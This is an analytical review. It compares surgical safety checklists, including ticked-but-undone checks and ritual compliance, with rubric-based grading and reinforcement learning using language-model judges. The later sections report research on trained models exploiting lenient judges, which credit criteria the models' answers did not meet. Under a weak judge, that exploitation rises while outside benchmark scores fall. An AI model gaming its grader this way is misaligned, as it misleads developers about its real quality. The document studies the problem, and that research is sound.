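Aveling and colleagues' study is evidence that mandatory reporting alone does not explain why completed checklists differ from what was done. They spent 112 hours observing two British hospitals and one in sub-Saharan Africa, which they call Mbile. Nobody at Mbile monitored the checklist or punished staff for skipping it, yet its records were the least accurate of the three. A nurse filled in the form alone, often without speaking to anyone, and always ticked the boxes for team introductions and marking the surgical site. Introductions never took place, and the hospital had no surgical markers. In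 one operation, the nurse recorded that the specimen was correctly labelled before it had been removed from the patient.

Staff at Mbile had other reasons to keep the form tidy. They did not trust the hospital or the courts to treat them fairly if something went wrong, and a form with gaps could be used against them. Nurses there were often young women, and the surgeons were all men with much higher status, so challenging one felt risky. The British hospitals had regular audits and could discipline staff who refused to take part. Teams there went through the checklist aloud, in front of everyone present, in every operation the researchers observed. The audits still missed the talking during the time-out and the surgeon who had left before the sign-out.

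Enforcement can get people to do the checks, at least where colleagues can hear whether they happen. Enforcing a form fails when one person can complete it alone and cannot question the people whose work it describes. The hospitals also differed in supplies, staffing and experience with the checklist, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of enforcement.

### Ritual compliance and decoupling

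A team can record a check as done without performing it at all. Ritual compliance is subtler, because the team stops and someone recites the items, but nobody thinks about the answers. Among Biffl and colleagues' observers, 9% wrote that most of the team paid no attention, and 4% wrote that the team was "just going through the motions".

Facey and colleagues' other paper from the Ontario hospital, *The ritualisation of the surgical safety checklist* (2024), describes two rituals. One was improvised, with teams performing the checklist in their own ways. The other was a scripted verification that the checklist had been done. The verification made up on paper for whatever teams had changed or left out, so the records showed each operation following the procedure. Together, the two rituals formed a ceremony that was hard to connect to patient safety and did not change the culture of the operating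 room.

A surgical time-out can be quick without being an empty ritual. In Copenhagen the median time-out lasted about 42 seconds, which is short for eight items but long enough to catch a wrong name. *Prospective Investigation of the Operating Room Time-Out Process* describes a hospital where most time-outs took less than a minute and at least one person was distracted in 10.2% of time-outs. Teams there still stopped ten time-outs because of a safety concern.

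In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) give a general account of why organizations keep up such ceremonies. They argue that many formal procedures reflect society's ideas of how an organization should be run more than the demands of its work. Adopting these procedures brings an organization legitimacy and resources, whether or not the work improves, and following them closely may even interfere with the work. The organization therefore keeps the procedure visible, relaxes its internal controls and lets daily work go on much as before, a separation Meyer and Rowan call decoupling.

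The Ontario hospital fits the description of decoupling well. The ministry was satisfied with the hospital's reported percentage, the surgeons worked as they liked, and nobody audited the figure. This could happen without a plan, and no one involved had much reason to end it. The theory is better at explaining why a gap between record and practice persists than how it starts. The software may be part of the cause here, because it put the closing discussion on a page that nurses had to go back to at the busiest moment of the operation. Facey and colleagues suggest building the form so that nurses record each phase when it happens, or abolishing the reporting requirement. If the software change alone made the records accurate, bad design would be more to blame than decoupling.

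### Fuller use and better outcomes

If incomplete use explains why checklists disappoint, patients should do better when teams complete the whole list. Two large studies found that they do. In *Effects of the Introduction of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist on In-Hospital Mortality*, van Klei, Hoff and colleagues (2012) examined the records of 25,513 adults at a Dutch university hospital. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of death fell by 15% once the hospital had introduced the checklist. The benefit appeared only where the checklist was complete:

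| Checklist | Odds ratio for death | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fully completed | 0.44 | 0.28 to 0.70 |
| Partly completed | 1.09 | 0.78 to 1.52 |
| Not completed | 1.16 | 0.86 to 1.56 |

Van Klei and colleagues concluded that the checklist's effect "depended crucially" on compliance. Yet a checklist that did nothing could produce a similar table. Suppose there are 600 planned operations with a 1% risk of death and 400 emergencies with a 5% risk. Teams have less time in emergencies, so they complete the checklist in only 20% of them, compared with 80% of planned operations. Then 1.6% of patients with a complete checklist would die, compared with 3.9% of the others.

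Something like this happened at the Dutch hospital, where, according to Biffl and colleagues, teams completed the checklist in full in only 39% of operations. They did so least often in urgent operations and with sicker patients. Statistical adjustment removes some of the resulting bias, but only for risks the hospital recorded. As in the Norwegian trial, teams may also have skipped checks because an operation was already going badly.

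The overall fall of 15% comes from comparing all patients before the checklist with all patients after it, so it doesn't have this weakness. Other changes at the hospital could still have contributed to the fall, but the 15% figure is a sounder estimate of the checklist's effect than the 56% reduction among patients with complete checklists.

Mayer, Sevdalis and colleagues, in *Surgical Checklist Implementation Project* (2016), studied 6,714 patients at five hospitals in Britain's National Health Service. Teams completed at least one of the checklist's three phases in 96.7% of operations and all three in 62.1%. Complications occurred in 16.9% of patients whose teams completed no phase and in 9.7% of those whose teams completed all three. After adjustment for the patients' condition and the difficulty of the operation, full completion was associated with 43% lower odds of a complication. It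 was not associated with fewer deaths, but deaths were too rare for a firm conclusion.

The comparison group in that result was small, about 220 patients whose teams completed no part of the checklist. In the larger groups, patients whose teams completed all three phases had a complication rate about 4 percentage points lower than those whose teams completed two. Those two were nearly always the sign-in and the time-out, so the groups differed mainly in whether the team completed the sign-out. The sign-out comes too late to prevent a mistake during the operation. It could improve recovery, because the team discusses what the patient will need, but 4 points is a lot to expect from a conversation that often takes less than a minute. Mayer and colleagues suspected that teams skip it when they are under pressure to start the next case. A completed sign-out may therefore indicate that the operation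 went smoothly or that the team was careful.

They acknowledged the second possibility, writing that they could not tell how far completion stood in for the team's existing attitudes to safety. This makes another of their conclusions too strong. They took the results as evidence that the quality of completion matters and that the checklist is not a tick-box exercise, but their data recorded only whether each phase was complete, so a hurried recital counted the same as a careful discussion.

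Researchers would have to raise completion at randomly chosen sites to separate the checklist's effect from the effects of the team and the patient. The Indian childbirth trial came closest, and its coaching improved practice but did not reduce deaths. Surgery may be different, but no comparable trial in surgery supports the idea that going from partial to full completion would halve deaths.

### Items or teamwork

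How much completing a checklist matters depends on how the checklist works. One account is that each item prevents a particular error, such as a forgotten antibiotic. The other is that the checklist gets people talking who otherwise wouldn't, which helps the team handle surprises.

Later researchers cite *Reality check for checklists*, a 2009 essay in *The Lancet* by the sociologist Charles Bosk and colleagues, for the view that a checklist's success depends on the social setting in which people use it. Catchpole and Russ (2015) extend this argument in *The problem with checklists*, concluding that if conversation protects patients, the particular items and even the checklist itself may hardly matter. An audit that counts ticks would then penalize a team that discussed the patient thoroughly but left boxes empty, and reward a team that answered every item but never really talked. But if the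 items themselves protect patients, auditors are right to insist on every one.

Catchpole and Russ also doubt that checklists are a good way to create teamwork. The checklists for an Airbus A319 have an average of seven tasks, each described in no more than three words and checked on the spot. They have no boxes to tick, and nobody signs them. The surgical checklist mixes such checks with prompts for discussion, and it is unclear when a prompt has been completed. A team must already communicate fairly well to use these prompts properly, so the teams that most need help may benefit least.

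In the eight-hospital pilot, one hospital improved as its use of antibiotics improved, and another improved with almost no change in the measured steps, which gives both accounts some support. *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (Armstrong et al., 2022) reviewed 300 studies covering more than 7 million operations. Only 38% of the studies gave any description of how teams completed the checklist. In those studies, the checklist was more clearly associated with better communication, understanding of the case and safety culture than with fewer complications or deaths.

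This could be because the checklist mainly changed teamwork, and teamwork had a modest effect on patients. It could also be because staff rated communication more kindly after a program meant to improve it. The other 62% of studies don't help decide between these explanations, because they record only whether a hospital used the checklist, which doesn't distinguish a checklist that failed from one that nobody carried out.

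### Rating how a team uses the list

Some researchers have responded by measuring the conversation as well as the items. Observers use WHOBARS, the WHO Behaviourally Anchored Rating Scale, to rate communication and teamwork while a surgical team uses the checklist. The scale is "behaviorally anchored" because it describes the behavior that earns a high or low rating. A newer tool, CheckPOINT, builds on WHOBARS and also covers the checklist items. An observer rates adherence to the checklist, effectiveness of communication, attitude and engagement, each from 1 (extremely negative) to 7 (extremely positive) (Turley and Brindle, 2026, *Mining the Gap*).

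Four separate ratings make ritual compliance visible. A team that recites every item while the surgeon looks at a phone can get a high rating for adherence, but not for engagement. Rennie and colleagues used CheckPOINT on their Belgian recordings and found engagement significantly lower than the other three. They also found that teams covered fewer items with electronic checklists than with paper ones, but that their communication, attitude and engagement did not differ significantly. An audit of items alone would have suggested that the electronic checklist was worse for teamwork too, as some researchers had feared.

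These ratings depend on an observer's judgment, a problem also raised in debates over whether to assess trainee doctors with checklists or overall ratings. Two observers of the Belgian recordings agreed well with each other, but an observer who rated the same recording again was only moderately consistent. The evidence for the tool is also at an early stage, and Rennie and colleagues were the first to use it outside the group that developed it, which included Turley. Their study compared the ratings with what teams had reported, not with what happened to the patients, so it doesn't show whether teams with high engagement have fewer complications.

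Another obstacle is the time CheckPOINT takes. A nurse can tick a box in a second, but a trained observer has to watch every time-out that a hospital wants to rate. Video lets observers do this later, replay what they missed, and stay out of the room, where their presence might change what the team does. But if a hospital published engagement scores and rewarded teams for them, staff would have a reason to look attentive whenever the cameras were on.

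## Where itemized criteria improve grading and training

Replacing a broad rating with several narrow questions often makes scores more consistent. An observer who rates a surgical team's engagement has to decide what separates a 4 from a 5, and may decide differently the next time. Language models are inconsistent in the same way when they rate answers on broad qualities. Some models trained on scores from narrow questions have improved even on tests that use no rubric.

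### Why narrow questions produce agreement

In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) tested AI agents on unsettled biomedical research questions, which have no answer key. When language models scored the answers along a few abstract dimensions, the rank correlation between judges was only 0.35. (A value of 1 means that two judges ranked the answers identically, and 0 means that their rankings were unrelated.) Jeong then had a strong model write five to eight criteria for each question and froze the list before grading began. With these checklists, the correlation rose to 0.82.

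One of the questions is whether treatments aimed at the glymphatic system, which clears waste from the brain, could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. Among other things, an answer must name a mechanism involving the protein AQP4, acknowledge that no such treatment has entered a clinical trial for Alzheimer's, and avoid claiming that one is proven.

Jeong's rule for writing criteria helps explain why judges agree on them. It allows "Identifies AQP4 depolarization as a candidate mechanism" but not "Discusses the mechanism well". A judge applying the vague version has to choose which mechanism matters and how much discussion is enough, and two judges can differ on both. With the specific version, a judge mainly has to decide whether the answer contains the statement. Freezing the list removes another source of disagreement, since every judge looks for the same things and a formula weighs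 them.

Specific criteria also make it harder for empty answers to score well. On the hardest questions, some agents stopped using their search tools and either declined to answer or answered from memory. According to Jeong, judges giving free-form ratings tend to give these replies partial credit for fluent prose, but the replies fail the checklist because they lack the required facts and sources.

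### Why agreement does not show accuracy

If a checklist requires the wrong fact, judges that apply it correctly will all mark good answers down, and they will agree perfectly. A language model wrote Jeong's checklists, and Jeong left the comparison with medical experts for later. The rise from 0.35 to 0.82 therefore shows that the scores became more reproducible, but doesn't show whether they became more accurate.

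In Jeong's separate check of the agents' citations, two model judges agreed with each other more than with a human reader about whether each cited paper supported the claim attached to it. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the models scored 0.755 with each other but only 0.29 and 0.51 with the human. Of 50 citations, the human rejected 6 and the models rejected 18 and 11. The models may have been too strict, or the human, who was not a medical expert, may have accepted papers that were on the right topic but didn't support the claim.

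Judges can also agree because they make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared model judges with human raters on seven collections of essays, dialogues and answers, mostly using criteria with several levels. On all seven, the models agreed with one another more than with the people. Even Jev, a judge that returns only probabilities and writes no explanations, shared the errors of ordinary language models. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with the 50% that independent errors would produce. Some of these shared errors may reflect the raters' unwritten conventions, since nearly all the judges were harsher than the people on six of the seven collections.

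Shared errors also make a panel of judges less informative than its size suggests. In Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the errors of ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes the panel equivalent to about 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or 3.5, independent judges. The panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) was equivalent to about 2.2. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

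*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a judge can mark a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same wrong answer itself. Specific criteria offer some protection. A judge can check whether an answer "states that antibiotics do not treat viral infections" even if it would get that fact wrong itself, because the criterion supplies it. The grade then depends on whether the person who wrote the criterion had the fact right.

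Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether clearer criteria make model judges agree more with people. They found the criteria on which five model judges disagreed most and had one of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite them more precisely. For news summaries, this modestly but clearly raised agreement among the judges, by 0.069. Agreement with human experts changed by −0.007, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.037 to 0.021. In medical conversations and everyday dialogue, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. The rewriting led the judges to a shared reading of the criteria, but nothing in the procedure ensured that the experts read them the same way.

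### Comparisons with human graders

Other comparisons with people are more favorable to rubrics. In *iRULER* (2026), a language model's essay scores agreed with experienced teachers' scores at 0.88 when it used a rubric and 0.76 when it didn't. The teachers had also scored by criteria, so the rubric also gave the model the same task as the teachers.

Gunjal and colleagues tested whether rubrics help model judges recognize the better of two medical answers. They took about 3,000 answers that clinicians had approved and had a model make a worse version of each, for example by removing a warning or adding an outdated claim. Judges of every size preferred the original more often with a rubric, and small judges improved most. Rubrics written from a reference answer worked best, but those written without one were also better than no rubric. The test suits rubrics because many of the changes removed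 or altered the kind of detail that criteria cover.

Model judges' verdicts on single criteria often match people's reasonably well. *LexRubric* (2026) reports that a model judge and legal experts agreed on 79% of them. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a training judge agreed with human annotators on 89% of 664 verdicts, though the annotators were two of the paper's authors. Agreement varies widely with the kind of item. In *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026), a model's agreement with human evaluators in scoring practice clinical exams was 0.41 overall, but 0.85 at stations where the student only had to talk to a patient, without analyzing documents. The human raters barely agreed with one another on the naturalness and fluency of the dialogue, so the model had no stable standard to match.

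Yes/no verdicts are easier to reproduce than graded ones, partly because there are fewer options to choose from. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) found that model judges' agreement with people scored 0.72 to 0.76 with yes/no verdicts and only 0.53 to 0.57 when the judges could also give partial credit. Random guessing among equally common verdicts would score about 0.50 with two options and 0.33 with three on the same measure, so most of the gap could arise even without the ambiguity that the paper attributes to partial credit.

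Reliable scores depend on more than the wording of the criteria. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) describes a system that keeps the judge's interpretation of each criterion constant, ties its verdicts to passages in the text and adjusts the scores to match how people use the scale. The system's scores agreed better with people's in most settings and changed less when the researchers reworded or reordered the criteria.

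### Using a checklist only when the judge is inconsistent

These results leave open whether every answer needs a checklist. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, had GPT-4o write checklists in six ways: using a baseline prompt, spelling out details of the expected answer, making the list half as long as the baseline, making it 1.5 times as long, revising its own draft, and using a prompt from earlier work. Eight judge models, ranging from small open models to GPT-4o, then used the checklists for pairwise comparison, choosing the better answer in each of 885 pairs, and for direct scoring, rating 250 answers from 1 to 5.

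Each judge first evaluated every case ten times without a checklist. The researchers then compared never using the checklist, always using it, and using it only where the ten verdicts varied by more than a set threshold. Selective use helped significantly in 20 of the 48 pairwise settings (six kinds of checklist for each of eight judges) and in none of the 48 direct-scoring settings.

When a judge picks the same answer ten times out of ten, a checklist has less room to help and may draw attention to something minor. Using a checklist only when the judge's choices vary saves effort, but it leaves consistent mistakes uncorrected, and the evidence on shared errors suggests there are many. Skipping the checklist was the worst policy for six of the eight judges in the pairwise task, though no way of writing the list was best for every judge.

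The failure in direct scoring is harder to interpret. Human annotators agreed more than 90% of the time in the pairwise data, but their ratings in the direct-scoring data correlated at only 0.35 for easy tasks and 0.52 for hard ones. With 250 answers and such noisy ratings, even a useful checklist could fail to show a significant benefit.

Furuhashi and colleagues also removed items one at a time for the smallest judge, Qwen2.5-7B. In checklists that had moved its scores away from people's, about 40% of the items were harmful, meaning that removing one brought the scores closer, usually by a small amount. Yet the researchers considered more than 85% of a sample of these harmful items usable, and many matched criteria that people had written. They took this as a sign that human ratings are inconsistent. Alternatively, the checklists may have given reasonable questions too much weight. For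 example, it is worth checking whether a letter has about 250 words, but a reader may hardly care about the length if the letter is otherwise excellent.

### Three ways to train on criteria

In training, a consistent judge matters because random errors in the reward obscure which answers are better. Rubrics can help even when an answer key exists. Chen and colleagues describe work in mathematics that uses them to penalize faulty reasoning that checking the final answer would miss. But rubrics are mainly attractive for tasks without an answer key, and the strongest evidence for using them there comes from three training experiments.

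Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on rubric scores for medical questions and did the same with about 20,000 science questions. For comparison, they trained the same model on ratings from 1 to 10 that a judge gave without a rubric. In their best version, the judge saw the criteria and gave a single overall score.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) introduces reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), which trains a model to follow instructions. The researchers took 130,000 instructions from real conversations with chatbots. For each instruction, small models wrote answers of varying quality. A large model, Qwen2.5-72B, then listed the ways an answer could fail and turned them into weighted yes/no questions.

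The model being trained, a version of Qwen2.5-7B that already followed instructions fairly well, then wrote two answers to each instruction. The large model scored each answer on each question from 0 to 100, repeating this 25 times and taking the average. Where code could settle a question, such as whether a text contains the letter R at least three times, a program also checked the answer, and the program's result counted for half the score on that question. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one question and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

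Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained Qwen3-30B to write research plans. A language model extracted a research goal from each of several thousand published papers, along with ten features that a good plan for that goal should have. One goal was to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. Its rubric required the method to be fully automatic, which the goal stated, and to have a rule for when to stop editing, which the goal didn't mention.

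A frozen copy of the original model graded the plans. It credited an item only if the relevant part of the plan also met seven general guidelines, such as being specific, justified and free of overlooked flaws. In early experiments the plans grew much longer, so the researchers penalized any plan over 750 words.

### Evidence that the answers improved

The three experiments used several kinds of test, which differ in how much they depend on rubrics:

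| Training | Test | Basis for the score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical rubrics | HealthBench | Model judge with physicians' rubrics | Up to 31% higher than with plain ratings |
| Science rubrics | GPQA-Diamond | Answer key | Up to 7% higher than with plain ratings |
| RLCF | InFoBench | Checklist of requirements | 78.1 → 84.1 |
| RLCF | FollowBench | Whether every constraint is met | 71.4 → 75.3 |
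| RLCF | IFEval | Programs that check constraints | 77.3 → 78.6 |
| RLCF | Arena-Hard | Rubric-free comparison by a model | 51.3 → 54.6 |
| RLCF | AlpacaEval | Rubric-free comparison by a model | 33.5 → 36.2 |
| Research-plan rubrics | Machine-learning goals | Human experts | Trained model preferred 70% of the time |
| Research-plan rubrics | Goals from several fields | Three model judges with rubrics | 12–22% higher than before training |

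The 31% improvement on HealthBench is the largest of these results but the weakest evidence. Physicians had written the test's criteria independently of the training rubrics, but GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and the test, so a model that had learned to get high scores from GPT-4o-mini would do well on both. GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, so the smaller gain there could not have come from learning what a judge scores highly.

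Some of the benefit also came from the reference answers behind the rubrics. In a smaller experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained models on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. Models trained on a judge's plain ratings scored 23.9%. The score rose to 31.7% when the judge saw a reference answer, 32.0% when it used a rubric written without a reference answer, and 35.9% when it used a rubric written from one. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric method significantly beat ratings against a reference answer, but a 0.3-point difference doesn't support that.

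RLCF provides better evidence that the list itself helped. When the researchers trained on scores from the same large judge without a checklist, performance on InFoBench fell from 78.1 to 76.1. One example suggests why. When asked for a single score, the judge gave 100 to both a correct Spanish translation of a greeting and a garbled string in several languages. With a checklist that asked whether the text was in Spanish and whether the translation was accurate, it gave them 95 and 0.

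The paper's title overstates its results. A reward model is trained on people's preferences to give each answer one score. Training with Skywork, a leading reward model, beat RLCF on both rubric-free tests, by 55.1 to 54.6 on Arena-Hard and by 44.8 to 36.2 on AlpacaEval. But training with Skywork made the model worse on IFEval and FollowBench, whereas RLCF was the only method to improve results on all five tests. Checklists were better for getting a model to do everything the user asked, but not for producing answers that a judge would prefer overall.

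Skywork was also better than the checklist at picking the answer people preferred on RewardBench, a test of reward models. On the test's harder chat questions, Skywork chose correctly 89.9% of the time and the checklist 80.7%. So the method that grades existing answers more accurately isn't always the one that trains a model better.

Goel and colleagues have the strongest evidence because it comes from human judgments. Twenty-five machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 research goals, with three experts for each goal. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons. When all three experts agreed, they chose the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the other plan for 2. The model's average rating rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. The experts also judged 84% of the rubric items to be at least necessary for a good plan.

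The results for medicine and other fields come from model judges using rubrics, and these judges agreed only weakly with experts (0.297, where 0 is chance). Training on medical goals also raised scores for machine-learning goals by 15%. Goel and colleagues suggest that the model learned what makes research plans good in general. But its rubric scores would also rise if it had learned to cover more points, and only the machine-learning results have expert ratings to rule that out.

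### What the successes have in common

Rubrics helped most where the task was a set of stated requirements. An RLCF checklist largely restates what the user asked for, so an answer that meets its items does most of what the user wanted. The gains were larger on InFoBench, which tests requirements, than on AlpacaEval, where the improvement shrinks to 0.9 points after a correction for answer length. *Autorubric* reports a small training run, also on following instructions, in which the share of answers that met every criterion rose from 26% to 37% while the average answer became 33% shorter. Training on a rubric therefore doesn't have to produce padding, at least when the instructions give no reason for it. This evidence is modest because the researchers used the same rubrics for the reward and the test, and used the 81 test prompts to choose the final model.

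In the successful runs, an answer also had to do more than name a topic. Goel and colleagues tested this by training a smaller model without the general guidelines, so that a plan earned credit for merely addressing a rubric item. According to a stronger judge, that model's plans satisfied 19.8% of rubric items, compared with 29.7% for a model trained with the guidelines. The stronger judge applied the guidelines too, which favored the model trained on them. A model trained with the general guidelines but without the goal-specific items also did worse, scoring 20.9%. Gunjal and colleagues likewise got worse results from four generic criteria, such as being concise and correct, than from rubrics written for each question.

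Breadth was valuable in these tasks. HealthBench rewards answers that cover many relevant points, and a model trained on full rubrics scored 37.2% there, compared with 34.9% for one trained only on essential criteria. The experts who read the research plans also valued coverage. They chose the trained model 77% of the time for addressing the requirements and 73% for soundness, but only 44% for clarity and 36% for feasibility, which includes avoiding unnecessary steps. The same training might have made the plans worse for a reader who wanted the simplest workable one.

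The judge must also be able to check each item. RLCF scored 75.3 on FollowBench when it combined programs with a large judge, compared with 73.6 for programs alone and 73.8 for the judge alone. Each can catch errors the other misses. For example, the program for the Spanish translation passed the garbled text that the judge rejected. RLCF also collected all its answers before training began, so the model could not keep finding new ways to exploit the judge. Even so, early versions sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer, until the researchers added a requirement to address the request directly.

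Goel and colleagues trained with fresh answers throughout, using a judge no stronger than the model it graded. After about 120 training steps, that judge's scores for the plans kept rising, but scores from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, no longer kept pace. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the weaker judge's scores. The researchers used the model from step 100, so the experts who preferred its plans did not see any from later in training.

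## When the judge credits a criterion that was not met

In Goel and colleagues' run, the two judges' scores diverged, which suggests that the model was learning to satisfy one lenient judge instead of the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often this happens by checking a training judge's verdicts one criterion at a time.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own weighted rubric from RubricHub, a large collection of machine-written rubrics. They trained the model twice for each subject, changing only the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that costs much more to run.

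Every 25 training steps, a reference panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the model's answers to 300 test prompts. Its verdicts were not used in training. The panel used the same rubrics, instructions and formula as the training judge, so any difference between its scores and the judge's comes from how they applied the criteria.

Before training, the researchers compared both judges with the panel's majority vote on the untrained model's answers:

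| Training judge | Subject | Agreed with panel | Wrongly credited | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors in training, cites the figures for GPT-4o-mini as evidence that rubric judges err mostly by crediting criteria that were not met. In medicine, its wrong credits do outnumber its wrong rejections, but the percentages are shares of all verdicts, and the panel found that the untrained model met only about 29% of the medical criteria by weight. On that basis, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited roughly 15% of the unmet criteria and wrongly rejected roughly 23% of the met ones. Wrong credits are still the greater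 danger in training, because they reward the model for something it should not repeat.

### The exploitation rate

To separate real improvement from mistaken credit, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit, and asked what share of them the panel rejected. They call this share the exploitation rate:

E = (w₁N₁J₁ + w₂N₂J₂ + … + wₙNₙJₙ) / (w₁N₁ + w₂N₂ + … + wₙNₙ)

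The sums cover every criterion for every test prompt, and wₖ is the weight of criterion k. Nₖ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not 25 steps earlier, and 0 otherwise. Jₖ is 1 if all three panel judges reject the criterion, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the only test prompt is the parent's question about a child with a cold:

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, step 100 | Training judge, step 125 | Panel judges accepting, step 125 |
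|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections | 10 | Met | Met | 3 of 3 |
| Names warning signs that call for a doctor | 7 | Not met | Met | 0 of 3 |
| Suggests ways to relieve the symptoms | 5 | Not met | Met | 3 of 3 |
| Says how long a cold usually lasts | 4 | Not met | Met | 1 of 3 |

The criterion about antibiotics doesn't count, because the judge had already credited it. The other three have a combined weight of 16, and the panel unanimously rejects only the one about warning signs, so the rate is 7/16, or 44%. Requiring unanimity keeps the estimate low, since the rate would be 11/16, or 69%, if two rejections were enough.

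The exploitation rate can rise even if mistakes don't become more common. If the judge wrongly credits 60 new criteria at every checkpoint while the correct new credits fall from 90 to 30, the rate rises from 40% to 67%. Real progress slowed in the weak-judge runs, which probably explains part of the increase in their exploitation rate, but the researchers also found more mistaken credits as training went on.

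### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end of the medical run, about two-thirds of the newly credited weight went to criteria that all three panel judges considered unmet. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

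Using a larger model did not prevent exploitation. The researchers repeated the medical run with the weak judge, using 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, at least two and four times the size of the original model. The panel gave these models higher scores, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

As an outside check, Mahmoud and colleagues tested both medical models on 1,000 HealthBench conversations:

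| Training step | Panel score, weak-judge run | HealthBench, weak-judge run | HealthBench, strong-judge run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 200 | 0.365 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.379 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.360 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The weak-judge model finished well above its starting point on both measures, but on HealthBench it peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain. The paper reports a 25% loss, but the scores it lists work out to 19%. Meanwhile, the training judge's score kept rising almost to the end, so a developer watching only that score would have had no reason to stop training.

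### How far to trust the panel

The panel members agreed with one another on 95% to 97% of verdicts. Because they could all be making the same mistakes, the researchers also compared the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each subject. They scored each judge using macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies met criteria and how well it identifies unmet ones, with 100 as a perfect score. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

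GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, level with the panel. This complicates the finding that a strong judge reduces exploitation without eliminating it. When the panel and GPT-OSS-120B disagreed, the experts might have sided with either, so some of the 15% to 28% of new credits that the panel rejected may have been correct. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their exploitation rates as a lower bound, but the unanimity rule does not protect against excessive strictness shared by all three judges, though it does protect against one judge's odd verdict.

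The results for the weak judge are more reliable. A panel that was equally strict throughout would not by itself make the exploitation rate climb, and HealthBench, which used different criteria and a different judge, also showed a decline late in training. But the researchers trained each configuration only once, so they can't tell how much the results would vary between runs. The expert comparison also used answers from older GPT-4 models, not from models trained to score well with a judge.

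### What the judges got wrong

To find out why the training judges had credited unmet criteria, the researchers collected 53,447 such cases from the four main runs. GPT-5.4 read each criterion along with the judges' explanations and wrote one sentence on what had gone wrong, without mentioning the subject matter. Grouping these sentences revealed three kinds of error. The examples here are invented and use the question about the child's cold.

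In 36.0% of cases, the judge credited a compound criterion when the answer met only part of it. For example, a criterion might require an answer to advise against antibiotics and explain that they do not work on viruses. A judge making this mistake would give full credit to an answer that only says "your child doesn't need antibiotics." The judges did this even though they were instructed to reject a criterion if any part was unmet.

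In another 34.6%, the judge gave credit for content that the answer did not state. For example, a criterion might require the answer to say that trouble breathing calls for urgent care. If the answer only says to "get help if your child seems worse", the judge might reason that this must include trouble breathing. But a parent who doesn't recognize the danger would not get the warning from that answer.

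In the remaining 29.4%, the judge accepted a related topic in place of the precise claim. For example, if a criterion requires the answer to say that needless antibiotics encourage resistant bacteria, an answer that mentions diarrhea as a side effect discusses the harms of antibiotics but doesn't make that point.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three categories of error occurred in nearly the same proportions for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect basic limits of checking answers against rubrics. That may be right, but their method makes a stable pattern more likely. It covered only cases in which the training judge was more lenient than the panel, and the three categories describe most ways of being lenient. One family of models also described and sorted all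 the errors.

These mistakes resemble the ticks for surgical checks that nobody had done. However, an AI judge has all the information it needs to verify a criterion, which the nurse often did not.

### Why errors that look small can take over

A judge that is wrong on a sixth of its verdicts sounds tolerable, and if its errors were random, it often would be. Gupta and Joshi give the formula. Let a be the chance that the judge credits an unmet criterion and b the chance that it rejects a met one. On average, a met criterion earns 1 − b and an unmet one earns a, so the advantage of actually meeting it is

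J = 1 − a − b

With the rough medical figures for GPT-4o-mini, J is 1 − 0.15 − 0.23, or 0.62. Random errors at those rates would weaken the signal by more than a third, but responses that meet the criterion would still earn more reward on average, so the errors would mostly slow training rather than misdirect it.

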